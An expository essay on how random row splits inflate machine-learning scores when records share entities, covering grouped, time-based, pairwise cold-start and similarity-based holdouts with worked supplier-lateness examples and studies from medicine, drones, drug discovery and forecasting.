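A model can recognise entities most easily when there are few of them and many input fields. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, examines this in models that identify drones by their radio signals. Researchers cut a few long recordings into many short segments, so a row split puts segments of the same recording in both the training and test sets. Shulman simulated two drone types, with 20 numbers describing each segment. One number carried a weak but real difference between the types, enough for 65% accuracy at best. The other 19 described only the background of the recording. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that a linear rule on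 19 such numbers can separate up to 19 recordings by type, however the types are assigned. With eight recordings of each type, 16 in all, a linear model can therefore memorise the type of every recording.

The simulation used a random forest, and the results matched the theory. When the recordings had no distinctive background, accuracy was about 63% with a row split and 62% with whole recordings held out. With a strong background, the row split gave 100% and the holdout about 50%, which is chance. Even with 32 recordings of each type, far too many to guarantee that a linear rule could separate them, the row split still gave 97%, because a random forest can learn more complicated rules. A purchasing model can tell entities apart even more easily because it receives the supplier code as an input, which distinguishes 400 suppliers as easily as four.

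### Carrying out the holdout

The type of entity to hold out depends on what will be new when the model is in use. The manufacturer will encounter both new suppliers and new parts, so it needs a separate test for each. Holding out suppliers does not measure the model's error on new parts, most of which may come from suppliers already on file.

Every record needs a group label, and all records with the same label must go on the same side of the train-test split. The label should identify the real entity, so if a renamed company has two codes, records under both belong in one group. Otherwise the model could train on the old code and recognise the company under the new one by its city and products. Some data sets have no usable identifier. In *Beyond Random Split for Assessing Statistical Model Performance*, Catania, Guerra and colleagues (2022) tried a substitute on network-security data,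 using a clustering program to group similar records. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, was about 0.91 with a random split, 0.85 with whole network captures held out and 0.82 with clusters held out. The clusters are only a stand-in for the real groups, and in this case they gave a harsher test.

Everything the software learns from data must then come from the training part alone. In *ERP-RiskBench*, a study of risky purchase orders, Mishra (2026) sets out a suitable sequence. The program fits the rule for filling blanks, the encoder, the scaler and the selection of inputs on the training records, in that order, and only applies them to the test records. Any synthetic examples go into the training part only. If the manufacturer fitted its encoder on all 400 suppliers before splitting, the encoder would include the held-out suppliers' codes, and the test would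 not show how the model handles unknown codes. A target encoder would be worse, because it would store each held-out supplier's average lateness, which is close to what the model is supposed to predict.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured the effect of one such mistake on blood samples from 59 people, 40 of them with Parkinson's disease. Each sample had 22,277 measurements of gene activity, and the model used the 50 most strongly related to the diagnosis. They scored the model by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.998 when they chose the 50 measurements using all 59 people, and 0.711 when they repeated the choice using only the people in each training set. Each person gave only one sample, so the model could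 not have gained by recognising anyone. The whole difference came from using the test people's diagnoses to choose the inputs. Choosing the measurements that varied most, without using the diagnoses, caused no inflation.

Fields computed from an entity's history must be blank when that entity is held out, as they are for a new entity. If a held-out supplier's record includes its average lateness over its last ten orders, for example, the model receives history that the test is supposed to withhold.

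Most models also have settings to tune, and tuning needs a second grouped split inside the training part. Suppose the manufacturer is deciding how strongly to pull the weights on supplier codes towards zero. If it compares settings on a row split, it will choose a weak pull, because large weights on the codes help with known suppliers. On a grouped split those weights are useless, and a setting that relies more on country and material will do better. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that tuning by row can select settings that exploit recognition even when the final test is properly grouped. The final score then correctly measures performance on new suppliers, but for a model tuned to known ones. A second split takes more computing time. With five outer parts, three inner parts and 20 candidate settings, the manufacturer has to fit the model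 5 × (3 × 20 + 1) = 305 times.

Finally, the error should be averaged both over records and over entities. Suppose the test holds out three suppliers with 900, 90 and 10 lines, and the model misses by 2, 4 and 8 days on average. The average over lines is 2.24 days, which mostly reflects the largest supplier because it has nine-tenths of the lines. Counting each supplier equally gives an average of 4.67 days. New suppliers usually start small, so the average over suppliers is probably closer to what a buyer will experience. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* instead limited the number of records per person, so that people with many recordings would not dominate.

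Both averages can hide a wide spread. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed scenario in which 30 people each contribute 20 segments of a brain-wave recording. They set accuracy at 97.0% for a row split and 71.0% when whole people are held out. Because these figures are invented for teaching, they give no evidence about the usual size of the gap. Within the 71.0% average, accuracy for individual people ranges from 50%, which is chance in this two-class task, to 95%. A purchasing manager would want the same breakdown by supplier, because a model that works for most new suppliers but fails badly for a few may need a different remedy from one that is mediocre for all.

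### Which split answers which question

Several splits keep all of an entity's rows together, in either the training set or the test set. They differ in how much computation they need and in which future conditions they simulate. The table shows them applied to the manufacturer's 400 suppliers, with the row split and the plain time split for comparison. The number of fits excludes tuning.

| Split | What stays out of training | Deployment question | Fits |
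|---|---|---|---|
| Row split | A random fifth of the lines | How large is the error on more lines like these, mostly from known suppliers? | 1 |
| Time split | All lines after a cutoff date | How large will the error be next quarter, with the usual mix of suppliers? | 1 |
| Grouped k-fold, k = 5 | Each fifth of the suppliers in turn | How large is the error for new suppliers that resemble the present ones? | 5 |
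| Leave-one-entity-out | Each supplier in turn | The same, with nearly all suppliers available for training | 400 |
| Time order with grouping | All lines after the cutoff, and all lines of the test suppliers | How large will the error be for suppliers that are new next quarter? | 1 per cutoff |

Grouped k-fold is the usual choice when there are hundreds of entities. With five folds, each entity is tested once, by a model trained on the other four folds. Leave-one-entity-out makes better use of a small data set, but AUROC can't be calculated on a test set of one patient, because it needs at least one case of each outcome. Leaving one entity out also makes its class slightly rarer in training. For example, if there are four recordings of each of two drones, holding out one recording leaves three against four. A model that has found no useful signal will tend to predict the majority class,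 which is always wrong for the held-out recording.

Many people repeat k-fold cross-validation with the rows in a new order to average out the effect of any one random division. With scikit-learn's GroupKFold, reordering the rows may not change the division, because by default it assigns entities to parts by their number of records. Datta and Miranda Soberanis shuffled their rows ten times and got the same division of people each time. Repeats on the same division can make results look stable, so it is worth checking that the division changed.

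Grouped splits do not imitate the passage of time unless they include a cutoff date. In ordinary grouped k-fold, a model may train on lines from month 25 and predict a held-out supplier's lines from month 3. If a port strike delayed everyone in month 3, the training data would already include its effect on the other suppliers' lines. To test on new suppliers and later dates together, the manufacturer could set a cutoff at the end of month 20 and hold out a random fifth of its suppliers. It would train on the other suppliers' lines whose outcomes were known by the cutoff, and test on the held-out suppliers' later lines. The held-out suppliers' earlier lines would go unused.

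The manufacturer could also test only on suppliers whose first order came after the cutoff. These suppliers are actually new, but there may be only a handful. Mishra's design combines date and vendor splits in a weaker way. It reserves the last 20% of records by date for the final test and groups by vendor only within the earlier 80%, so earlier vendors can reappear in the final test.

### How large the gap has been

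Datta and Miranda Soberanis also reanalysed 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom had Parkinson's disease. The AUROC was 0.892 with a row split. It was 0.780 in one analysis and 0.693 in another when each person's recordings were kept together.

The AUROC of 0.780 is the average of five values, one for each test group in a single division of the 32 people. Each group has only six or seven people, and only eight of the 32 are healthy, so one person can change a group's AUROC considerably. The five values had a standard deviation of 0.13. The average could also vary between 0.76 and 0.81 depending on the order in which the program processed people with equal numbers of recordings.

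The 0.693 comes from ten random divisions, so it depends much less on one lucky or unlucky grouping. Calculating the AUROC within each test group and averaging, as before, gave 0.723 over these ten divisions, which accounts for about 0.06 of the drop from 0.780. The other 0.03 comes from the method of calculation. The 0.693 was calculated by pooling the predictions from all five test groups before computing the AUROC. Pooling compares patients scored by one model with healthy people scored by another, and the five models' scores may not be on the same scale.

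The 0.693 is a better comparison for the 0.892 than the 0.780 is, because the pooled comparison changed only the grouping, while the analysis behind the 0.780 also used a different training share and different class weights from the row split. The estimated inflation in the pooled comparison was 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.33. The model still ranks new people better than chance, but much less well than the row split suggested.

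A second data set contained about 140 home voice recordings from each of 42 patients, and the model predicted a score for the severity of their disease. R², the share of variation that a model explains, fell from 0.105 with a row split to −0.037 with patients held out. A negative value means that the model did worse than predicting the average. A random forest did even worse, at −0.483, so a more flexible model did not help.

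Shulman found a similar collapse on real drone signals. His classifier had to tell two drone models apart, using four independent recordings of each. Its macro-F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each drone and then averages the two results, fell from 0.74 with a row split to 0.46 when he held out one whole recording at a time. A score near 0.5 is chance. Another of his analyses that kept recordings whole gave 0.52. The three-against-four imbalance described above may explain some of the difference between 0.46 and 0.52. Both scores suggest that the classifier had learned little that carried over to a new recording, but eight recordings are too few to estimate how much did.

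There is little evidence from procurement. Mishra used 251,734 records from a multinational company's purchasing log and flagged 3.8% of them as risky, mostly because the amounts on the order, the goods receipt and the invoice did not match. When the data were split by date and vendor, the best model had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.651, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect classification. A random split raised the coefficient by 0.08 to 0.12.

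This is weak evidence about unseen vendors. The comparison changed both the dates and the grouping, and Mishra describes the result of grouping alone only as "intermediate". Mishra also derived the labels from rules about mismatched amounts rather than from outcomes observed later, and measures of those mismatches were among the model's most important inputs. A model that has largely relearned a rule gains less from recognising a vendor than one that predicts late deliveries.

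The statistics also contain an error. Mishra compared pairs of models over five test parts with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which measures how consistently one model beats the other. If two models are equally good, each of the five differences is equally likely to favour either model, giving 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/32, or 0.031, for a one-sided test, and twice that for a two-sided test. Seven of the paper's ten p-values are below this minimum, at 0.016 (1/64) or 0.008 (1/128), which would require at least six and seven test parts respectively. These tests compared models, not ways of splitting the data, but the error is a reason to treat the paper's other figures with caution. The paper's result is in the same direction as those of the medical and drone studies, but its size should not be assumed to hold for another company.

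### Counting entities, not records

A grouped test can have thousands of records and still be imprecise, because records from the same entity tend to be wrong in the same way. Suppose the manufacturer holds out 20 suppliers with 125 lines each. The model's average miss differs between suppliers with a standard deviation of 2 days, and individual misses vary around each supplier's average with a standard deviation of 4 days. The standard error of the overall average is

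√((2² + 4²/125) ÷ 20) ≈ 0.45 days

Treating the 2,500 lines as independent would give a standard error of √((2² + 4²) ÷ 2,500) ≈ 0.09 days, which is five times too small. With 1,250 lines from each supplier instead of 125, the standard error would still be 0.45 days, but holding out 80 suppliers instead of 20 would halve it to 0.23. This is a good reason to rotate the test through all 400 suppliers instead of relying on one small group.

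In Shulman's simulation, the 95% interval around the grouped accuracy also shrank, from ±0.13 to ±0.03, as the number of recordings per drone type rose from 2 to 32. For the real drone data, he calculated the interval by resampling individual predictions and got 0.44 to 0.47. This interval is too narrow because the method treats thousands of segments from eight recordings as separate evidence. His two grouped results, 0.46 and 0.52, differ by more than the interval's width.

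Datta and Miranda Soberanis resampled whole people, which avoids this mistake. The manufacturer can do the same by drawing 400 suppliers at random with replacement, taking all the lines of each supplier drawn, and recalculating the average error. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval. If only five suppliers were held out, no calculation will make the interval reliable, and a list of the five errors is more informative.

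### Whether the test is too pessimistic

Most of the manufacturer's future orders will go to suppliers it already uses, so a test in which every supplier is new overstates the company's average error. Saeb and colleagues found that 28 of 62 studies using phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions split their data by record, and their paper led to a related dispute. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains a response from two of the paper's reviewers and a reply from Saeb and colleagues.

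Little argued against holding out whole people as a general rule. Standard theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, and a random split by record keeps it the same. People differ, so removing a whole person leaves a test set unlike the training set. The model may then do badly because the training data lack a necessary part of the pattern, and the test would understate what the method can do. He supported this with voice recordings in which every person's measurements differed detectably from everyone else's. He also warned that splitting by person can't remove other shortcuts. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can use age to tell them apart and still pass a test on new people from the same study.

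Saeb and colleagues replied that a diagnostic model has to work on people it has never seen. If a study recruits people at random from the target population, a held-out person represents future patients as well as anyone else would. They had also checked this by simulation, testing each trained model on ten newly generated people. Holding out people gave an error close to the error on the new people, while splitting by row gave one that was far too low.

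Little's recordings came from the same home-monitoring data that Datta and Miranda Soberanis later reanalysed. Their result fits his observation that people differ greatly, but it also shows why the test must include that difference. A doctor who used the model on a new patient would have done no better than by assuming average severity. Saeb and colleagues have the stronger case about how a model performs for a new entity.

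The two sides largely agree on how to test a model on known entities. Varoquaux, the other reviewer, argued that a model meant to follow a known patient should be tested on that patient's later measurements. Saeb and colleagues accepted this, and added that a random row split is wrong even for known patients, because it lets the model use a patient's future to predict the past. The manufacturer should therefore use a time split to estimate the error on known suppliers.

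A grouped test has a second, smaller pessimistic bias because the tested model trains on fewer entities than the final model will. Saeb and colleagues measured this with models that recognised six activities, such as walking and sitting, from 30 people's phone-sensor data. The error was 9% when the model trained on half of the people and about 7% when it trained on all but one. A row split gave 2% in both cases, so training on more people closed only a small part of the gap between the two tests.

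*Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs, recommends running both kinds of split, on the grounds that one overestimates performance and the other underestimates it. The true figure depends on the mix of future cases and need not lie halfway between the two estimates, so the two errors should be weighted by the expected shares of seen and unseen entities, as in the first section's formula.

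The weighting can change which model a company should choose. Model A, the first section's example, misses by 3 days on known parts and 6 on unseen ones, or 3.12 overall. Suppose model B uses only attributes and misses by 3.4 days on known parts and 4.8 on unseen ones. B would have the lower error in an entity holdout. But with unseen parts making up the same 4% of lines, B's overall error is 3.46 days, so A is better overall. B would be better only if unseen parts made up more than a quarter of the lines. The manufacturer could also use A for known parts and B for unseen ones, which would reduce the overall error to 3.07 days and the error on unseen parts from 6 to 4.8.

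An entity holdout can also be too optimistic. The manufacturer selected the suppliers on file and, in many cases, kept them because they performed well. Next year's newcomers will not yet have been screened on performance. They may also come from a country or trade that the manufacturer has never bought from. If the model's error is clearly larger for the few real newcomers in the time-ordered test than for the held-out suppliers, the larger figure is safer for planning, despite its wide interval.

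## Testing new combinations and related entities

A purchase-order line names a supplier and a part, and either can be new. Only the supplier is new when the manufacturer finds a second source for an old bracket, and only the part is new when a long-standing supplier makes a new bracket. Usually both are known, and sometimes both are new. The model has different information in each of these four cases. A test that holds out only suppliers mixes known parts with new ones, so it cannot give a separate error for each case.

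### Four tests from one data set

In *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, Park and Marcotte (2012) proposed reporting a separate score for each case. They noted that a few researchers had recognised the problem earlier, but that most cross-validations in biology and chemistry did not account for it.

The manufacturer can build all four tests from its 50,000 lines. It draws a random fifth of its suppliers (80 of 400) and, separately, a random fifth of its parts (1,200 of 6,000). It excludes every line with a drawn supplier or part from training. If orders are spread evenly over suppliers and parts, the lines divide as follows.

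| Supplier | Part | Share of lines | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 32,000 |
| New | Known | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% | 8,000 |
| Known | New | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% | 8,000 |
| New | New | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 2,000 |

The both-known case also needs a test, so the manufacturer keeps a random fifth of the 32,000 lines out of training. That leaves 25,600 lines for training, about half of the full data set. All four errors then come from the same trained model, so differences between them cannot be due to different training data.

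Real purchasing data divide less neatly. If the manufacturer has only ever bought a part from one supplier, removing that supplier from the training data also removes every line for the part, so both the supplier and the part are new to the model. If every part had a single supplier, no test line would combine a new supplier with a known part. The manufacturer should therefore sort the test lines after the split, by checking which supplier and part codes still occur in the training lines.

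When the supplier and the part both appear in the training data, an order line may be a repeat order or the supplier's first order for that part. Because the manufacturer may reorder a part from the same supplier for years, a random fifth of these lines will mostly test the model on repeat orders. To measure the error on first orders, the manufacturer has to keep all lines for each tested combination of supplier and part out of training.

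### How precise the smallest test is

The both-new test has only a quarter as many lines as the new-supplier test but is nearly as precise, because precision depends more on the number of suppliers than on the number of lines. If misses vary as much as in the previous section's example, the standard error is 0.23 days for the new-supplier test, which has 80 suppliers with 100 lines each, and 0.24 days for the both-new test, which has the same 80 suppliers with 25 lines each. Differences between parts, which this calculation ignores, would add a little to both standard errors.

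If orders are uneven and one supplier accounts for half of the 2,000 both-new lines, the standard error rises to about one day. It is also larger for small companies. With 5,000 lines and 40 suppliers, the both-new test would contain 200 lines from eight suppliers, and its standard error would be 0.76 days even if the lines were spread evenly. If 3% of lines arrive more than a month late, those 200 lines would include only about six such deliveries, too few to test a model that predicts them.

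Holding out two-fifths of the suppliers and two-fifths of the parts would raise the both-new share to 16%, but it would leave at most 36% of the lines for training. A better solution is to divide the suppliers and the parts into five groups each and fit the model 25 times, each time leaving out a different combination of one supplier group and one part group. Every line then serves as a both-new test line exactly once, and the result draws on all 400 suppliers.

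### Why one combined score misleads

Park and Marcotte studied methods that predict whether two proteins interact. Because both members of the pair are proteins, there are only three cases: both known, one new, and both new. Each of the seven methods they tested had significantly different scores in the three cases. The usual random split did not reveal these differences because both proteins were known in more than 99% of its test pairs. It therefore measured performance almost entirely on a case that covers only 19.2% of the 241 million possible pairs of human proteins. One protein is new in 49.2% of those possible pairs, and both are new in 31.6%.

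In purchasing, most future lines pair a known supplier with a known part, and Park and Marcotte accept a random split for anyone interested only in such pairs. For an overall figure, the manufacturer can weight the four errors by how often each case occurs. It should count the lines with both a new supplier and a new part directly, because companies often take on a supplier when they need a new part. If new suppliers (0.12% of lines) and new parts (4%) arrived independently, a line with both would appear about once every ten months, so the true rate is probably much higher than that.

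The two cases with one new entity also need separate scores, because either can be harder. *GRAM-DTI* (2025) presents a model that predicts whether a drug acts on a particular protein, called its target. It reports an AUROC on the Hetionet data set of 0.98 for known pairs, 0.92 for new targets and 0.86 for new drugs. On the Activation data set, the score was 0.91 for both known pairs and new drugs, but 0.83 for new targets. Similarly, a company cannot assume that new suppliers are harder to predict than new parts just because another company found that they were.

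### A baseline that only counts links

A model can do well on known pairs by memorizing each member's record separately. Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, tested whether this was happening in drug discovery. They examined DeepPurpose, a deep learning program that uses the chemical structure of a ligand (a small molecule such as a drug) and the amino acid sequence of a protein to predict whether the two bind. It was trained on data from BindingDB, a public database of binding measurements, covering 10,416 ligands and 1,391 proteins.

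For 3,084 ligands the data contained only positive (binding) results, and for 6,539 only negative ones. A model could therefore get every training record right for these ligands, 92% of the total, by memorizing a single answer for each. About half of the proteins also had only positive or only negative results. Chatterjee and colleagues calculated the share of each protein's records that were positive and found that it had a rank correlation of 0.94 with DeepPurpose's predictions.

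They then compared DeepPurpose with a baseline called the configuration model, which has no access to structures or sequences. If each record is a link between a ligand and a protein, the baseline uses only the number of positive and negative links that each one has in the training data. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, both models had an AUROC of 0.86. Chatterjee and colleagues also ran three separate tests, with these AUROC scores:

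| Test pairs | DeepPurpose | Link counts only |
|---|---|---|
| Ligand and protein both known | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Known ligand, new protein | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Ligand and protein both new | 0.61 | 0.50 |

DeepPurpose's score of 0.76 on new proteins does not show that it can handle new entities, because the baseline, which had no information about those proteins, scored 0.77 from the ligand's record alone. The baseline fell to chance only when both the protein and the ligand were new, because it then had no counts to use. The study did not test new ligands with known proteins, so it covers three of the four cases.

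Chatterjee and colleagues also shuffled the structures among the ligands and the sequences among the proteins, but left each ligand's and protein's record of positive and negative results unchanged. The AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. A ligand's new structure was chemically wrong, but it could still distinguish that ligand from the others, as a supplier code does.

Their conclusion that DeepPurpose disregards the attributes is a little too strong. DeepPurpose's score of 0.61 ± 0.07 is above chance, though it leaves room for only modest learning from chemistry. MolTrans, which represents molecules more elaborately, had the same weakness. Its AUROC was 0.95 for known pairs and 0.57 for pairs in which both members were new.

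The team's system, AI-Bind, balances the training records so that each ligand and protein has both positive and negative examples. It also learns to represent molecules from much larger collections, including 19.9 million compounds, without using binding results. On the balanced data, its best version scored 0.75 when both the ligand and the protein were new, compared with 0.65 for DeepPurpose and 0.61 for MolTrans. The 0.75 is not directly comparable with the BindingDB scores because some of the negative examples in this test were inferred from how far apart the ligand and protein were in the network of known links.

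The manufacturer can build a similar baseline by taking the overall mean lateness and adding the supplier's usual deviation from it, then the part's, using zero for any new supplier or part. If the full model is no better than this baseline in any of the four tests, it gains nothing from country, weight or material. The model may still be useful for known suppliers, because past lateness is evidence about future lateness. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* makes a similar point about proteins, some of which have many recorded links because they really are central to cell survival. It recommends using baselines and controls before trusting or dismissing link counts.

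### Newer models

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TAPB*, looked for the same shortcut in two more recent programs, DrugBAN and TransformerCPI. They replaced either the drug or the protein with random numbers and examined how the trained models arranged the cases internally. Positive cases still clustered together when only the drug was random, but they were much more scattered when only the protein was. The models had therefore learned which proteins usually have positive results. The evidence comes from plots of training cases, so it does not measure how much accuracy depends on the shortcut, but the check is quick because it needs no retraining. The manufacturer could scramble every part attribute and see whether its model's predictions change.

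*Drug-Target Interaction/Affinity Prediction* (2025), a review, describes harsher tests in which a ligand has only positive results in the training data and only negative results in the test data, or the reverse. A model that has only memorised each ligand's usual result will do worse than chance on these tests.

*ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict interactions between drugs, using 1,900 approved drugs and 565,731 recorded interactions. It compared eight specialised models and a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned for the task. Every model's AUROC was between 0.15 and 0.44 lower on pairs of new drugs than on pairs of known ones.

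The models' ranking also changed. MKG-FENN was the best of the nine on known pairs, at 0.999, and the worst when both drugs were new, at 0.563, where it predicted an interaction for 99.96% of pairs. DeepDDI scored 0.997 on known pairs, 0.819 with one new drug and 0.672 with two. The language model was seventh on known pairs, at 0.916, but first when both drugs were new, at 0.764.

Liang and colleagues also tested two commercial language models on the task without further training, using a subset of 800 drugs. When both drugs were new, GPT-4o scored 0.710 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.751, while the best further-trained open model scored 0.798. "New" has a weaker meaning here because all the drugs are approved medicines and may have appeared in a language model's original training text.

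A large fall does not prove that a model relied on link counts, because pairs of new drugs could be harder for other reasons. Liang and colleagues found one such reason when they checked whether a database listed an enzyme, transporter or target shared by both drugs. The further-trained Llama model detected about 90% of the interactions between new drugs with a listed shared molecule. For pairs without one, it detected 40% of the interactions that change a drug's concentration in the body and 62% of those that change its effect. Masking the names of the shared molecules lowered the model's AUROC on pairs that had them, so it was using this information. Two of the specialised models had access to the same database but did little better on pairs with a shared molecule than on pairs without one, so supplying a useful attribute does not guarantee that a model will use it.

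### New codes for nearly old parts

The definition used so far, which counts an entity as new if its code is absent from training, can include near copies of training entities. For example, a bracket may get a new part number when an engineer moves a hole by two millimetres. If the manufacturer holds out that number, the older bracket stays in training with the same material and almost the same weight. The model can then predict the new part from the older one, so the test gives little indication of how it would do on a new design.

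In *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry*, Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in a model that predicts the product of a chemical reaction. They removed one type of reaction, the chloro Suzuki coupling, from the training data. Accuracy on that type fell by less than 10% compared with a model trained on 1,000 examples of it. Accuracy fell much further when they removed every kind of Suzuki coupling, because the model had predicted the missing type mainly by learning from the related couplings.

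The comparison model was important because some reactions are hard to predict even with examples. The manufacturer could use the same design by training one model without any castings and another with some of them, then testing both on the remaining castings. The second model's error would show how hard castings are to predict even with examples, and the difference between the two errors would be due to novelty.

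Related entities often share an origin, which the data may already record. Reactions, for example, come from patents, and one patent usually lists many variations on the same reaction. With a random split, the model of Bradshaw and colleagues gave the correct product as its first answer for 65% of reactions. With the same amount of training data, accuracy was 58% when they kept each document's reactions on the same side of the split, and 55% when they did this for each author's reactions. The manufacturer could group parts by drawing number without the revision letter, or by the engineering project that produced them, without having to define similarity.

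### Grouping by similarity

When the files do not record which parts are related, software can infer it from the parts' attributes. In drug research, *Drug-Target Interaction Prediction with PIGLET* describes keeping similar drugs on the same side of the split as a harder test than assigning each drug to a side at random. *ReLaG* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) offers a general method. The user chooses a measure of distance between items, and the program links every pair closer than a threshold. It then looks for groups with many links inside them and assigns each whole group to training or test.

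Putting all linked items in one group would be simpler, but a single accidental link could then join two unrelated families. ReLaG allows for accidents by giving each group a score:

links inside the group − γ × pairs inside the group

Here γ is the probability that two unrelated items fall within the threshold by chance. The program looks for the grouping with the highest total score. Suppose γ is 5% and there are two families of five brackets, each with 8 links among its 10 pairs. Each family scores 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, for a total of 15. If one stray link connects the families, merging them gives 17 links among 45 pairs and a score of 17 − 2.25 = 14.75, so they stay separate. With two links between them, the merged score would be 15.75, so the program would merge them.

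Lavertu and colleagues tested the method on simulated peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. They generated two independent data sets, each with 15,000 peptides in 1,000 families. They split one into training and test parts and used the other to represent production, the cases a model receives once it is in use. With a random split, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.86 on the test part but only 0.74 in production, because 98.4% of the test peptides lay within the threshold distance of a training peptide. When they split the data by ReLaG's groups, only 1.9% of the test peptides were that close, and the test and production correlations differed by 0.005 on average.

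Both data sets were simulated and built from separate families, as the method assumes, so the test favoured the method. On eight real data sets, random splits again gave higher scores than splits by similarity, but no production results were available to confirm which scores were right. The simulation also included another program, DataSAIL, which left 46.5% of the test peptides close to a training peptide and still gave a score within 0.004 of the production score. Having many test peptides close to training peptides is therefore a reason to suspect a score, but their number does not measure how inflated the score is.

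### How different the test parts should be

Any such split depends on how the user defines similarity. Two brackets may be the same size and made of the same steel, but if one needs a special coating from an outside firm, their delivery times may be very different. The distance should therefore depend mostly on attributes that affect lateness. The threshold matters as much, since a low one leaves near copies on both sides of the split and a high one merges most parts into a few huge groups.

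Lavertu and colleagues set the threshold by comparing the training data with production cases whose outcomes are still unknown. They choose the value at which training groups are about as far from one another as new production groups are from the training data. A simpler option for the manufacturer is to measure the distance from each part it introduced last year to the most similar older part, then adjust the split until held-out parts are typically that far from the nearest training part.

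Sometimes no threshold makes the distances match. In BELKA, a public competition to predict which molecules bind to proteins, every training molecule contained a chemical core that was missing from one set of test molecules. ReLaG found no threshold that worked there. According to Lavertu and colleagues, a later analysis found that none of the roughly 2,000 teams had beaten random guessing on that set. If the manufacturer's new parts were this different from its old ones, no split of the old data could estimate the error on them.

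A split can also make the test much harder than the model's actual work. Suppose that 70% of last year's new parts were revisions of old ones, with an average error of 4.5 days, and 30% were new designs, with an average error of 9.5 days. The average over all new parts is 6 days, the figure used in earlier sections. A split that removes every relative of the test parts would give an error of about 9.5 days, which is right for new designs but much too high for new parts in general. Holding out every steel part would make the test harder still, and the result would be irrelevant to a manufacturer that has always bought steel parts and will keep buying them.

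## Forecasting for an entity with no history

The models described so far predict one order line at a time. A time-series forecaster predicts a sequence, such as how many units of a part the manufacturer will use in each of the next six months. Its main input is past values of that sequence, which a new part doesn't have. An order-line model given a new supplier still has the part, the quantity and the country, but a forecaster given a new part may have only calendar information.

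### What the past provides

Soni, Das and Guduguntla (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Viability of Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting*, trained a gradient boosting model on hourly readings from 862 road sensors. Its inputs were the readings from 1, 24 and 168 hours earlier, averages and standard deviations over recent hours, calendar fields such as hour and weekday, and a code for the sensor. A newly installed sensor would have usable values only for the calendar fields.

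Even a short history shows a series' scale, such as whether the manufacturer uses 5 or 500 units of a part a month, and recent values show its current level and trend. The seasonal pattern takes at least a full cycle to appear, so a part launched in June has no data on December use until that December.

A new product's sales volume is hard to estimate from similar products. *RAID* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares two Amazon smart speakers, the standard Echo Dot and its children's edition. Their descriptions are nearly identical, but the standard model sold 112 times as many units a week. Their weekly sales had a correlation of 0.95, so a forecast for the children's edition could have used the standard model's seasonal pattern, but not its sales level. The same data contained 55 pairs of products with very similar descriptions and sales that differed at least tenfold.

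This makes the overall mean a much worse guess for quantities than for lateness. In the earlier example, predicting the mean for a new supplier gave an error of 5 days, compared with 3 days for a known supplier. If sales differ by a factor of 100 between products, the mean is far too high for most products and far too low for a few.

Forecasting software may also be unable to run on an empty history. A *time-series foundation model*, such as Chronos, TimesFM or Moirai, is a neural network trained on thousands of series from many fields and then used to forecast an unfamiliar series from its recent values. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, Chronos divides the history by its mean, which fails when there is no history; TimesFM reads values in blocks of 32; and Moirai needs at least one block. The user has to supply a substitute for the missing history, and the forecast then depends on that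 substitute, just as the prediction for an unknown supplier code depends on the value the encoder substitutes for the code.

### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

Developers of foundation models often call their forecasts "zero-shot". The term can cover three separate claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Nobody trained the model on this series | Keep the model's parameters fixed and do no tuning on the test data |
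| The model receives no history of this series | Remove every past value of the series from the input |
| The model did not see this series in pretraining | Use data recorded after the model's release, or search its pretraining data |

Most published tests support only the first claim. Soni and colleagues, for example, kept the foundation models' parameters fixed but gave them the recent history of every series. They also warn that developers often include three of the study's four data sets (M4, Traffic and ETTh1) in pretraining data. A good score on those sets may therefore come partly from recall.

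*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) uses two newly collected datasets to try to rule out such exposure. One has 7,478 vehicle counts, taken every second at a junction in Iași, Romania, and the other has 12,407 hourly readings of electricity on Poland's national grid from 2024 and 2025. A third set, daily prices of an American share fund since 1993, can't serve this purpose because it is old public data. The six foundation models tested generally beat simple statistical methods on the two new sets. On the Polish data, the best models had errors of about 4% when forecasting 12 hours ahead, compared with 13% for a running average.

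New data only partly settle the matter. Electricity use follows similar daily and weekly patterns every year, so a model trained on earlier years of data from the Polish grid would already have learned much of what the test requires. The new data must also have been recorded after the training data's cutoff date, which developers don't always publish. Michael and colleagues always supplied a history, so their test provides no evidence on the second claim.

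For a part that the manufacturer launches tomorrow, the first and third claims are automatically true because nobody has sales figures to train on, so the manufacturer needs to test only the second. The third matters again if the manufacturer compares models on past launches in a public data set, since a foundation model may have been trained on those products' entire sales histories.

### A test built from past launches

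The manufacturer can test a forecaster on parts it has already launched. It holds out all data on some of these parts, trains on the others using only data from before each held-out part's launch, and forecasts the held-out parts' first months of use from their descriptions and the calendar. It then gives the forecaster the first month of real use and forecasts again, repeating this with 4 months, 12 months and longer histories. Plotting the average error against the number of months provided shows how poor the launch forecast is and how quickly it improves.

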